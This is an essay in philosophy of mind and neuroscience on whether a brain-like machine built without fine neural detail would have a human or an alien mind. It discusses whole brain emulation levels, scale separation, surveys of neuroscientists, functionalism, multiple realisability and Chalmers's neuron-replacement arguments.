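# Would a brain-like machine built without fine neural detail have a human mind or an alien one?

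## The claim, and what it means to leave detail out

A brain-like machine is a computer system that follows the brain's general plan: many small units signal to one another along connections arranged roughly as they are in animal and human brains. No existing machine reproduces everything in a brain. Builders usually keep the pattern of connections and leave out most of the underlying biology. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what kind of mind, if any, such a machine would have. Some expect a mind much like ours, and some expect no mind at all. Others, whose claim is discussed here, expect an intelligent system with a mind quite unlike a human one.

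1. The human mind emerges from the whole brain, fine detail included.
2. Intelligence can arise from less than the whole brain.
3. So a machine that has the brain's general plan without the fine detail may be intelligent, but its mind will differ in character from a human mind.

A property is emergent when a whole system has it because the parts act together, and no part has it alone. A single car, for example, can't be a traffic jam. Fine detail means brain features below the level of which neuron connects to which, such as ion channels, receptor types, chemical signals, and the shape of a neuron's branches.

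Robin Hanson doubted Premise 2 in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*. He thought it would be strange if engineers soon found a design for human-level intelligence far simpler than the brain, when natural selection favours tissue that needs few resources and has still left brain cells very complex. The success of large language models makes that doubt hard to sustain, because they finish sentences as a person would on an architecture unlike the brain's. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers, using jet engines and a metal frame.

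The step to the conclusion is the weaker part of the argument. If premise 1 is true, the detail contributes to the mind, but it may not contribute much, and something cruder might make the same contribution. Coffee alters chemical signalling across much of the brain, and the drinker remains recognisably human. Two people's brains differ in countless small ways without either person being alien to the other. We would need some further reason to think that the change is large and affects the character of the mind before concluding that the result is alien.

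Leaving detail out could in fact end in any of four ways:

1. The system does not work. Its activity dies away, or runs out of control as in a seizure, and nothing intelligent appears.
2. The system works and is human-like.
3. The system works like an impaired human: a familiar kind of mind with a deficit, as after a stroke.
4. The system works and is alien: intelligent, far from people in several respects, and not well described as a person with something missing.

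The claim is that the fourth outcome would occur, which requires fine detail to matter a good deal to a mind's character but little to its intelligence. If fine detail matters to neither, the machine is human-like, and if it matters to both, the machine is broken or impaired. The three steps give no reason to think that fine detail affects character so much more than intelligence.

Informed people disagreed widely about this in the online comments on *No software/hardware separation in the brain*. One side argued that so many mechanisms might matter that at least one of them probably does, even if the case for each is weak. A computational neuroscientist with 23 years in the field replied that he had considered many such mechanisms and still expected a rough simulation to have something very like average human experience, though it would not reproduce anyone's experience exactly. The number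 of possible mechanisms is a fair reason to expect that some omission will have some effect, but it doesn't help us choose between the four outcomes.

### The parts of a brain and the parts of a model

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives input through branching fibres called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where a spike typically releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use. Ion channels are protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, and a cell's mix of channels determines, for instance, whether it fires steadily or in bursts. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole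 groups of neurons respond to their ordinary input.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses between each pair. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists complete connectomes only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest human sample was about a cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons. According to the report, electron microscopy also captures very little about receptor types, ion channels or which transmitter chemicals are present. Most of the fine detail is therefore missing from such a connectome before a modeller chooses what to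 leave out.

To simulate the map, a modeller puts a model neuron at each node. The usual choice is a point neuron, which takes little computation. It has no shape or internal chemistry, adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version uses the equation τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI, where V is the voltage, V_rest the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time over which the effect of old input fades. When V reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. Richer models, in the tradition of Hodgkin and Huxley, include the opening and closing of ion channels. Compartment models divide the neuron's branches into segments, each with its own voltage.

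The simplest example of a machine with the brain's plan but little of its detail is a network of point neurons wired according to a connectome. Many people find it natural to think that this would be enough. *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum's philosophical paper on uploading minds, starts from the idea that an upload seems at first to need only a connectome.

### What a model can leave out

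"Leaving out detail" can mean three different things. A model can be physically coarse, with every neuron represented as a point and every synapse as a single number. It can lack whole components, such as neuromodulators, a body, or innate drives. Innate drives are the inherited sources of reward and aversion, like hunger or the desire for company, on which learning builds. A model can also lack a history, having the layout of an adult brain without the growth and years of experience that shaped every real one.

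According to Medical Xpress (2014), Kathinka Evers and Yadin Dudai argued in an article on the aims of brain simulation that a brain is always the result of what its owner has experienced so far. Evers, who led the ethics work of the European Union's Human Brain Project, held that neglecting this history would severely limit any simulation.

These omissions are largely independent. A modeller can add a very coarse version of dopamine to a network of point neurons by broadcasting one number to every cell. Another can build a patch of cortex with realistic ion channels but no body, hunger or past. What gets left out also depends on how the machine is made. A fine enough scan of an adult brain captures at least part of its history along with the wiring, because experience has changed the synapses. A machine built to the brain's general plan starts without that history, so its builders have to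 raise it somehow or leave the history out.

This makes it hard to tell which omission caused a given result. If a network of point neurons with no body and no childhood turned out intelligent and very strange, we could conclude little about ion channels, because the missing body or the missing childhood might explain the strangeness. A fair test of the claim would keep components and history the same and change only the level of neural detail, and hardly any machine running today comes close to meeting that condition.

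### Human-like in what respect?

"Differs in character" is vague unless we say in what respect. A system can differ from people in at least five respects, and it can be close to them in one and far in another.

Behaviour is what the system does and says across a range of situations. The pattern of errors is where it goes wrong. Two systems can both score 90% on a test yet miss entirely different questions, and making the same mistakes is often better evidence of a shared method than getting the same answers right. Motives are what the system seeks and avoids when nobody tells it what to want. Inner workings are the steps it takes to get from input to output. Experience is whether there is anything it is like to be the system and, if so, whether it resembles what people feel. There is no agreed test for experience, so evidence on the other four bears on it only through some theory of consciousness.

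An alien mind, then, is an intelligent system that differs greatly from people on several of these five measures and is not merely an impaired human mind. The last requirement excludes, for example, a person who has lost the ability to recognise faces. That person makes errors that other people do not make, but their motives and most of their behaviour are still ordinary, and a neurologist can describe the whole condition as a human mind with one ability missing.

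Intelligence, the ability to learn and to solve a wide range of problems, is a separate question from all five. A machine could do every job as well as people do without sharing any of their desires.

### Simulation, emulation and the 2008 roadmap

Douglas Hofstadter asked an early form of the question in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He described thinking as the interaction of symbols, large patterns of neural activity that stand for things in the world, and asked whether the symbols could be separated from the neurons and run on something else. If symbols interact by rules that don't involve neurons, anything that follows those rules should think in the same way. But the separation won't fully work if what a symbol does depends on the particular cells that carry it. According to Stephen Cass's review of Hofstadter's 2007 book on the self, Hofstadter had come to hold firmly that any system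 able to represent a rich enough set of symbols could become self-aware, whether it was made of neurons or transistors. That view concerns experience, and it leaves open whether a self-aware machine made of transistors would have human motives or make human mistakes.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes what it would take to scan a particular human brain and run a software model of it. The report relies on a distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, and an emulation, which also reproduces the inner causes of those results at some stated level of detail.

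They state the distinction between simulation and emulation formally. They treat the brain as a state x that changes step by step, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A model with quite different inner dynamics that gets the right outputs through a clever choice of G is only a simulation.

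Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write convincingly in the diarist's style. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory. On the five measures, the model is close to the diarist in behaviour when the questions stay near what the diary covers, but far from the diarist in inner workings.

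Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "at some stated level of detail". Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, a participant in the workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each region as a working unit, connected to others |
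| 3. Analogue network population | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages, state of modulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites within parts of cells |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, levels of gene expression |
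| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Point neurons on a connectome belong at level 4. For this claim, fine detail begins at level 5. Most artificial neural networks resemble level 3.

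Lower levels in the table need much more computing power but less understanding from the builder. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a builder with all the right low-level parts could succeed without knowing why the whole works. They give the example of synchronised oscillations. If the brain uses these to bind features into one percept, and they emerge from the properties of neurons, then a correct model of the neurons will oscillate whether or not the builder planned for it. The same reasoning is the best support for the claim, because a builder who works at level 4 automatically gets only what emerges from level 4, and must know about anything that depends on the chemistry to substitute for it.

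A brain simulation also needs a criterion for success. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project in Lausanne, accused a rival group at IBM of faking its simulation of a cat's brain. According to Sebastian Seung in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the accusation cast doubt on the whole enterprise, including Markram's own project, because anyone can run a vast number of equations and call the result brain-like. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a series of success criteria. The lowest levels require only data, namely a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that joins the two, and the next three are grades of emulation.

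A functional emulation shows a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the pattern of a waking brain. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. An individual emulation resembles one person's brain more than any other, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The authors list three further achievements above these, which they set aside as poorly understood: filling a human social role, having the same kind of experience as the original, and being the same person.

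The dispute over alien minds is mostly about the species-generic grade. A machine that lost someone's memories would miss the individual grade but still be perfectly human. An alien mind is one that misses the species-generic grade but could still do, say, all the tasks of some human job, which is the paper's example of filling a social role. The paper's diagram places the social role after species-generic emulation, but the paper says it is not obvious how the criteria relate. A machine that could do the job without the human repertoire would meet the later criterion without meeting the earlier one.

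### Scale separation and noise

Whether a builder can stop at level 4 depends on scale separation, the condition in which one can predict large-scale behaviour without tracking what happens at smaller scales. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. These interactions produce a few large patterns of light, called modes, which grow and decay by their own rules, and a physicist can simulate the modes accurately without following individual atoms. Computers have scale separation too, since electric currents and logical operations are far enough apart in scale that one can emulate the logic and ignore the currents. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) makes the same point by noting that a Nintendo emulator has to get the bitwise operations right, while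 the quality of the original silicon is irrelevant.

Turbulence is the opposite case. Large swirls feed small ones and small disturbances grow into large ones, so there is no gap between scales below which a model could leave out detail. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating all of the small-scale flow.

Linssen and Koene (2025) describe the brain as ranging in space from molecules to whole-brain electric fields, and in time from under a millisecond to years. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places in that range where there may be a gap between scales, which would let a model leave out the finer detail. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for signal and strength might replace the chemistry. Another is between individual molecules and their concentrations. They think a gap above the level of the neuron is less likely, and they accept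 that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no gap exists. They also cite an experiment that complicates leaving detail out. Houweling and Brecht found that stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions, so very small events do sometimes affect behaviour.

A failure of scale separation would be a much bigger problem for emulating a particular person than for emulating a generic human mind. Engineers cannot simulate every eddy behind an aircraft wing, so they replace the small ones with tuned approximations and still get a usable figure for the drag. The simulated flow differs in detail from the real one but is of the same kind. Similarly, a brain model without scale separation might diverge from the person it copied but still have an ordinary human mind, if its approximations were good enough.

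The brain's own noise gives some further reassurance. By the strict definition above, no model can simulate a chaotic system for long, because tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a brain very probably does too. But random fluctuations also disturb neurons all the time, and people still think coherently. They therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model will still diverge from the original, but along a path the original might itself have taken.

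Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop, went further in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He argued that the brain has many mechanisms that make its activity predictable, so that its regions can work together. His examples were bursts of spikes, nested rhythms and redundant groups of neurons that fire in the same pattern. A system with so many ways of cancelling small errors should also tolerate a modeller's small errors.

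The argument from noise covers only errors that behave like noise, and many omissions do not. Noise pushes a neuron one way and then the other, and much of it cancels out over many neurons. Leaving serotonin out of a model causes an error in the same direction in every cell that serotonin would have reached, for as long as the model runs. A brain's tolerance for noise is no evidence that it would tolerate a constant error. The argument is therefore a decent reason to accept rounding a synapse's strength to a few digits, but a poor reason to leave out a chemical system.

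### What experts expect to be enough

Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked participants at the 2007 workshop what level of detail whole brain emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about higher-level models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but thought that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and the cell's internal messengers would probably take level 6 or deeper. The sample was tiny, as the report names thirteen participants, several of them philosophers and one an economist. The consensus range also includes both models that leave out the fine detail, at level 4, and models that include much of it, from level 5.

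Koene told Muehlhauser that those involved mostly agree the report was not a roadmap, because it concentrates on scanning structure and neglects how to work out what each piece of tissue does with its inputs. He suspected, though he stressed this was only a hunch, that spike timing would often be enough but that some places would need deeper modelling, for example to tell types of synaptic receptor apart. If he is right, no single level of detail suits the whole brain, and it is more useful to ask which details matter in which places.

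Later work by the same community did not settle the question. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) wrote that a model finer than the point of scale separation gains no fidelity, while a coarser one lacks relevant functions. He added that nobody knows where that point lies. For his forecasts, he drew the level at random from around the electrophysiology range. In 2020, the Carboncopies Foundation still called scale separation a hypothesis.

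The best recent evidence of what neuroscientists at large believe concerns memory. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of them specialists in the physical traces of memory and 279 with work at a large conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. A majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules, by type and location. These views are compatible, since the strength of a synapse may depend on which receptors sit in it. Together they give some support to leaving out fine detail, but they don't show confidence that a wiring diagram alone would be enough.

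The respondents also estimated the chance that an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memory behaviour could in theory be built from its well-preserved brain. The median was 40%, rising to 62% if the builders also had electrical recordings from that same animal. The 40% estimate assumed the builders had detailed electrical measurements of every type of brain cell in the species, so respondents were judging whether generic fine detail could replace an individual's own, not whether a model could work without any. Response rates were low, at 12.1% for the memory specialists and 7.3% for the conference group, and some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation.

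*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) put the same statement about memory to 22 people who work on preserving human bodies for possible revival, and 81% of those who gave a standard answer agreed. The paper acknowledges that the field attracts people who already hope that structure is enough, so the figure adds little. Agreement also doesn't prove the majority view. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviewed the evidence behind that view and concluded that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still lacking.

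The claim also covers more than memory. Someone could believe that synaptic strengths alone store the memory of a first day at school, and also that receptors and neuromodulators set how anxious, curious or sociable that person is. If both beliefs were right, a machine that reproduced only the synaptic strengths would remember the day but might feel nothing recognisable about it. None of these surveys covered motives, errors or temperament.

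Zanichelli and colleagues describe which biological details a faithful emulation needs as "a central, unresolved question". They do set a demanding minimum for calling a model an emulation at all: an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting neuromodulator systems, and roughly all of the body's neurons. A model with point neurons on a connectome does not meet it. But this minimum is a definition, and they are clear that meeting it would not make a model faithful. They regard the necessary level of detail as a strictly empirical matter and propose to settle it in small animals first. They would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish larva or fly, and find out which details a model of that animal needs.

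## Philosophical arguments that the right organisation is enough

Experiments on small animals could show which details a model needs to behave as the animal does, but not, by themselves, that the model also thinks or feels as the animal does. For that step people rely on philosophical argument, and most arguments in favour start from functionalism. Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, which other mental states it leads to, and what behaviour follows. They define pain, for example, without mentioning nerve cells, as the state that bodily damage usually causes and that in turn causes worry, wincing and a wish for it to stop.

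The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, explains the idea with a simple two-state machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. When it receives a 1 in the first state, it outputs "Odd" and moves to the second. When it receives a 1 in the second state, it outputs "Even" and moves back. There is nothing more to being in the first state than this pattern, so a machine made of gears and one made of transistors can both be in it. A functionalist thinks pain is like that first state, except that a human mind has vastly more states and inputs.

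A system has a given organisation only if it would also respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Block imagines shouting "one" at a bucket of water twice. Afterwards, someone could label the water's arrangement at the first shout as the first state, label the heat it gave off as "Odd", and continue until the bucket matched the machine's whole record. But the bucket isn't counting, because it would not have responded correctly to a different series of shouts. The requirement to respond correctly to other possible inputs matters a great deal when we replace neurons.

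### Putnam and the octopus

In the 1960s the main rival to functionalism was the identity theory, according to which each type of mental state simply is a type of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected that many animals with very different nervous systems seem to feel pain, from mammals to octopuses. If the identity theory were true, some single physical and chemical state would have to occur in all of them whenever they were in pain, and also in any extraterrestrial that could feel pain. He thought this was very unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument like this:

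1. At least some types of mental state can occur in physically different types of system.
2. If a type of mental state can do that, it cannot be identical to any one of those physical types.
3. So at least some types of mental state are not identical to any one physical type.

The first premise is the thesis of multiple realisability, and if it is true, the conclusion follows. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" rather than a brain state.

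The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that explanations of behaviour can also ignore much physical detail. Suppose someone in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be fairly sure that the next digit will be another 1. That prediction depends on what the person saw, knows and intends. Countless patterns of nerve and muscle activity could carry out the intention, and studying them one by one would not reveal what they have in common.

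This is a good argument for describing minds at a high level, but the prediction would also hold for a very strange mind that knew the emergency number and wanted an ambulance. Putnam's argument has a similar limit. If it works, pain does not require one particular chemistry, but we still don't know how much of a human brain's organisation a system needs to have human pain. Functionalists disagree about that. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism, which differ over which level of organisation matters for consciousness. A functionalist who picks a low enough level can accept that the human mind depends on the whole brain, including its fine detail.

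### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gave the best-known argument that a system's organisation determines its experience. He specifies organisation by listing the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on outside input. Sandberg and Bostrom use a similar update rule to define emulation. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that if a conscious system has a certain organisation "at a fine enough grain", any other system with that organisation, in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experience.

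There are two ways to deny that the right organisation is enough. Some opponents think a silicon copy of a person's organisation might have no experience at all. Philosophers call this possibility absent qualia, where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Others think the copy might have different experiences from the person's, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. This possibility, called inverted qualia, is closer to the idea of an alien mind, although the copy keeps the person's whole organisation and only the experience differs.

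The fading qualia argument is a reply to the first group. It starts by assuming that they are right, and tries to derive something absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into such a copy gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job for its neighbours. The organisation would stay the same throughout.
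3. The person has rich experience at the start and none at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.
4. If it vanished at a single step, swapping one neuron could turn a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known basic law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, someone halfway along would be conscious but have only faint experiences. He would see a dull pink where he once saw bright red, and would still sincerely describe a bright red, because his organisation produces the same judgements as before.
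6. This person would be rational, attentive and wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. We know of no case like that.
7. So the assumption is probably false, and the silicon copy is conscious.

John Searle described the halfway stage differently. In his version, the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain could correspond to the patient's new belief that something has gone terribly wrong, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced would have done. I think he is right, as long as beliefs have to make some difference to how a brain works.

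The argument does not rule out inverted qualia, since a gradual shift from red to blue would not make anyone badly mistaken about how vivid or varied their experience was. For that case Chalmers uses dancing qualia. He considers a series of systems that leads from the person to the copy in ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in experience while differing in at most a tenth of their parts. Surgeons install the relevant chips in the first system as a backup circuit with a switch. When someone flips the switch back and forth, the person's experience of an apple should change from red to blue and back. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person notices nothing, even when staring at the apple. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that experience could change so much without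 a rational and attentive person being able to notice.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denied that this is absurd, since introspection might well miss a real difference in such a case. He has a point, because the experiment holds fixed everything that could change the subject's report, so a report of no change isn't evidence either way. Chalmers's own paper has a better argument. The molecules in our neurons are replaced all the time while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on the material as well as the job, our own qualia might be constantly changing without our knowledge. It is hard to see why a swap to silicon should matter when these everyday swaps do not.

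Chalmers accepts that these arguments make his conclusion plausible but don't prove it. He also admits that the switch cannot test, for example, whether a large change in speed would alter experience, or whether two physically identical systems with different pasts might have different experiences. He thinks the past matters only through the physical structure it leaves behind. On that view, a machine that never had a childhood could still be human-like, but only if its builders gave it the structure a childhood would have produced.

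### What each replacement has to do

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not justify leaving out anything that affects how the system works. Chalmers's chip takes in "electrical signals and chemical ions" and produces the right electrical and chemical outputs. If glia, the brain's other main type of cell, play a role, the surgeons have to replace them too. Searle suggested that a patient with silicon parts might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers answered that the chips would then not have duplicated the organisation, so his principle "does not even come into play".

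Suppose a neuron's firing rate r depends on the electrical input I from its neighbours and on the concentration m of a neuromodulator in the fluid around it, so r = f(I, m). While the neuron's owner is calm, m stays at a resting level, m₀. An engineer studies the neuron in this state and builds a chip that follows the rule r = f(I, m₀). The chip gives the right spikes for every possible electrical input at that resting level, but it has no sensor for the neuromodulator. If the chip replaces the neuron, the other neurons receive exactly the spikes they would have received before, as long as the owner stays calm.

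Then a fire alarm goes off and the level of the chemical rises. A real neuron of this type would now respond twice as strongly to the same input, but the chip still responds as it did at rest. One such chip probably makes no difference. If every neuron of the type is a chip, the owner may understand the alarm but feel no urgency, or may be unable to concentrate on getting out, depending on what the doubled response does in a real brain. Either way, his organisation now differs from the original person's. The fading qualia argument doesn't help here, because changes in experience that come with changes in functioning are ordinary, as in Chalmers's own example of falling asleep.

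The chip was not an adequate replacement even before the alarm because, like the bucket, it matched the record so far but was not set up to respond correctly in other conditions. So the principle of organisational invariance guaranteed nothing about the owner's experience even while he was calm, although an observer who tested him only in the laboratory would have found nothing wrong.

The engineer can fix the chip by adding a sensor and using the full rule, f(I, m). Once every neuron is a chip, the system no longer needs the chemical, because it could broadcast a number that rises and falls as the concentration would have done. Chalmers's argument supports leaving out the substance as long as its effects are kept. Some of those effects are slow. If the neuromodulator also controls which synapses strengthen overnight, a chip that reproduces the neuron's spikes but not this learning will gradually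 make its owner a different person.

Chalmers remarks that the neural level probably suffices for a brain, and that a coarser one might. This is weak support for point neurons, because it is only an estimate and his argument doesn't depend on it. He also says what the parts are, but little about how many states each part has. A point neuron has a single voltage, but capturing how a real neuron's next spike depends on its past may take many more variables, some of which would describe fine detail.

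*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes a related point about the "Neuron Doctrine", the assumption that spikes are the only brain activity that matters for thought and consciousness. Someone who rejects the doctrine may think that consciousness needs the brain's actual chemistry, or only that a program would be enough if it tracked more than spikes. People who hold the second view can accept everything in Chalmers's paper and still expect a machine without fine neural detail to have a mind unlike ours.

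No real model will match a brain exactly, and the principle covers only exact matches of organisation. Chalmers assumes that basic laws don't contain sudden jumps, which suggests that a very small difference in organisation should cause only a small difference in experience. This gives some reassurance to a builder whose approximations are good, but he doesn't say how small the difference in organisation must be. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) reaches a similar conditional result. If consciousness depends on a system's internal causal and computational organisation, then anything with that organisation has it. The paper leaves open which variables matter and how much approximation is tolerable.

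It may also turn out that very few materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires. Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have this organisation. The philosophers Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta raise a similar worry based on brain chemistry.

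### Coarse minds and fine brains

The same problem of grain affects Putnam's argument. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that multiple realisability looks plausible only because its defenders describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers say that humans and octopuses share a mental state, pain, because both avoid harm and guard their wounds, but then compare the two nervous systems closely and find them different. A close comparison of the behaviour would also find differences, and a loose enough description of the nervous systems would make them similar. Bechtel and Mundale think types of mental state and types of brain state match up across species when we describe both at the same grain.

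They support this with the history of brain mapping, in which researchers have constantly compared species and learned about human vision from monkeys. Ken Aizawa, who defends multiple realisability, replied that such comparisons would be possible and useful even if different brains produced the same mental state in different ways. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* raises a different difficulty. We can describe sight more and more finely, from vision to colour vision to normal three-colour vision, but it isn't obvious what the matching series of descriptions of brain cells would be.

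I think the charge is a useful warning to both sides. Someone who expects the machine to be human-like because it will hold conversations and pursue goals is relying on a coarse description of the mind. The opposite view, that the machine will be alien because it has no ion channels, starts from a detailed description of the brain and assumes without argument that a difference at that level will still be large when we describe the mind in ordinary terms.

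The octopus is also weak evidence about these machines. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones, and that altering one protein in the chain can block lasting memories but leave short-term ones intact. Aizawa answers that the proteins vary from species to species. Even so, all the animals in Putnam's argument have neurons with ion channels and chemical transmitters. If they share mental states, that suggests minds can survive large changes in the brain's layout when much of its chemistry stays the same. No animal keeps the layout without the chemistry, as a machine built to the brain's general plan would.

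Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed the charge into a test for multiple realisation. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' article on *The Multiple Realization Book*, they require two systems to do the same thing in different ways, with the differences being part of how each system does it. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two count as different realisations because they remove the cork by different mechanisms, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull the cork.

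Polger and Shapiro then argue that few of the usual examples pass. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, which looks like the same ability in different tissue. But they saw less well than normal ferrets, and their sight was good to the extent that the hearing area had rearranged itself to resemble a visual area. Memory is another common example, since sea slugs and people both have it. Polger and Shapiro prefer to say that "memory" covers several different mental abilities, and that the physical differences are accompanied by psychological ones.

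Defenders of multiple realisability have several replies. Aizawa and Carl Gillett argue that scientists routinely accept that one property can have many physical bases, and find cases at every level from proteins to social behaviour. Aizawa adds that one change in a system can compensate for another, so that the result is exactly the same, not just similar. Carrie Figdor points to brain scans in which different people, or one person on different occasions, use different areas for the same task. The Notre Dame reviewer of Polger and Shapiro's book finds much of it convincing but thinks they may make identity too easy to establish. Polger and Shapiro suggest that a silicon mind psychologically like ours might turn out to have parts relevantly like those of our brains. The reviewer responds that if circuits and neurons can count as relevantly alike, this starts to look like multiple realisation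 after all.

Human colour vision shows how much can depend on classification. The light-sensitive proteins in the eye's colour receptors differ slightly among people with normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett treat this as one ability with several physical bases, and Aizawa defended the example again in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022). Polger and Shapiro treat it as ordinary variation within one type. Nobody in this dispute thinks these people have alien minds. A difference in fine detail can affect what someone sees and still be far too small to change what kind of mind they have.

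So the corkscrew test doesn't settle what happens when a builder leaves out ion channels. Leaving them out could be like changing the corkscrew's metal, changing its levers, or removing its screw, and we can't say which until we know what the channels do.

### Block's two functionalisms

Functionalists take the roles that define mental states from different places, so two of them could agree about every fact of a machine's construction and still disagree about whether it shared our mental states. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block distinguishes commonsense functionalists, who define pain by the causes and effects that everyone knows about, such as injury and wincing, from scientific functionalists, whose view he calls psychofunctionalism. Scientific functionalists define pain by its role in a finished scientific psychology, which may include reaction times, memory limits and internal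 steps that ordinary people have never heard of.

Block tests commonsense and scientific functionalism on imaginary Martians. We trade with these Martians, read their novels, watch their films, and find them no more different from us than other people are. Then psychologists discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. The Martians learn things that are innate in us and vice versa, compute what we would look up in memory, and reason with a few axioms and many rules where we use many axioms and few rules. Commonsense functionalists can say that the Martians have beliefs and pains just as we do. Scientific functionalists who base their psychology on humans have to deny this, which Block considers human chauvinism.

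Block thinks commonsense functionalism has the opposite fault, because it would count some mindless things as having minds, such as a robot body whose "brain" is a crowd of little men following a rulebook. It is also too coarse to capture much of what we feel. Tannin gives wine a distinctive taste, but most people know almost nothing about that taste's causes and effects, so a definition based on common knowledge could not distinguish it from another equally obscure taste. A machine might meet every commonsense condition for having human sensations and still differ from us in ways those conditions don't cover.

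William Lycan suggested a stricter approach, which includes human physiology in the theory that defines mental states and so would tie pain to fine detail by definition. Block objects that this makes the chauvinism worse, since it would exclude intelligent Martians and perhaps simple animals that feel pain. Such a definition also could not settle the question about brain-like machines. If human pain requires human ion channels by definition, a machine without them lacks human pain, but we still don't know how its own states feel or what they make it do.

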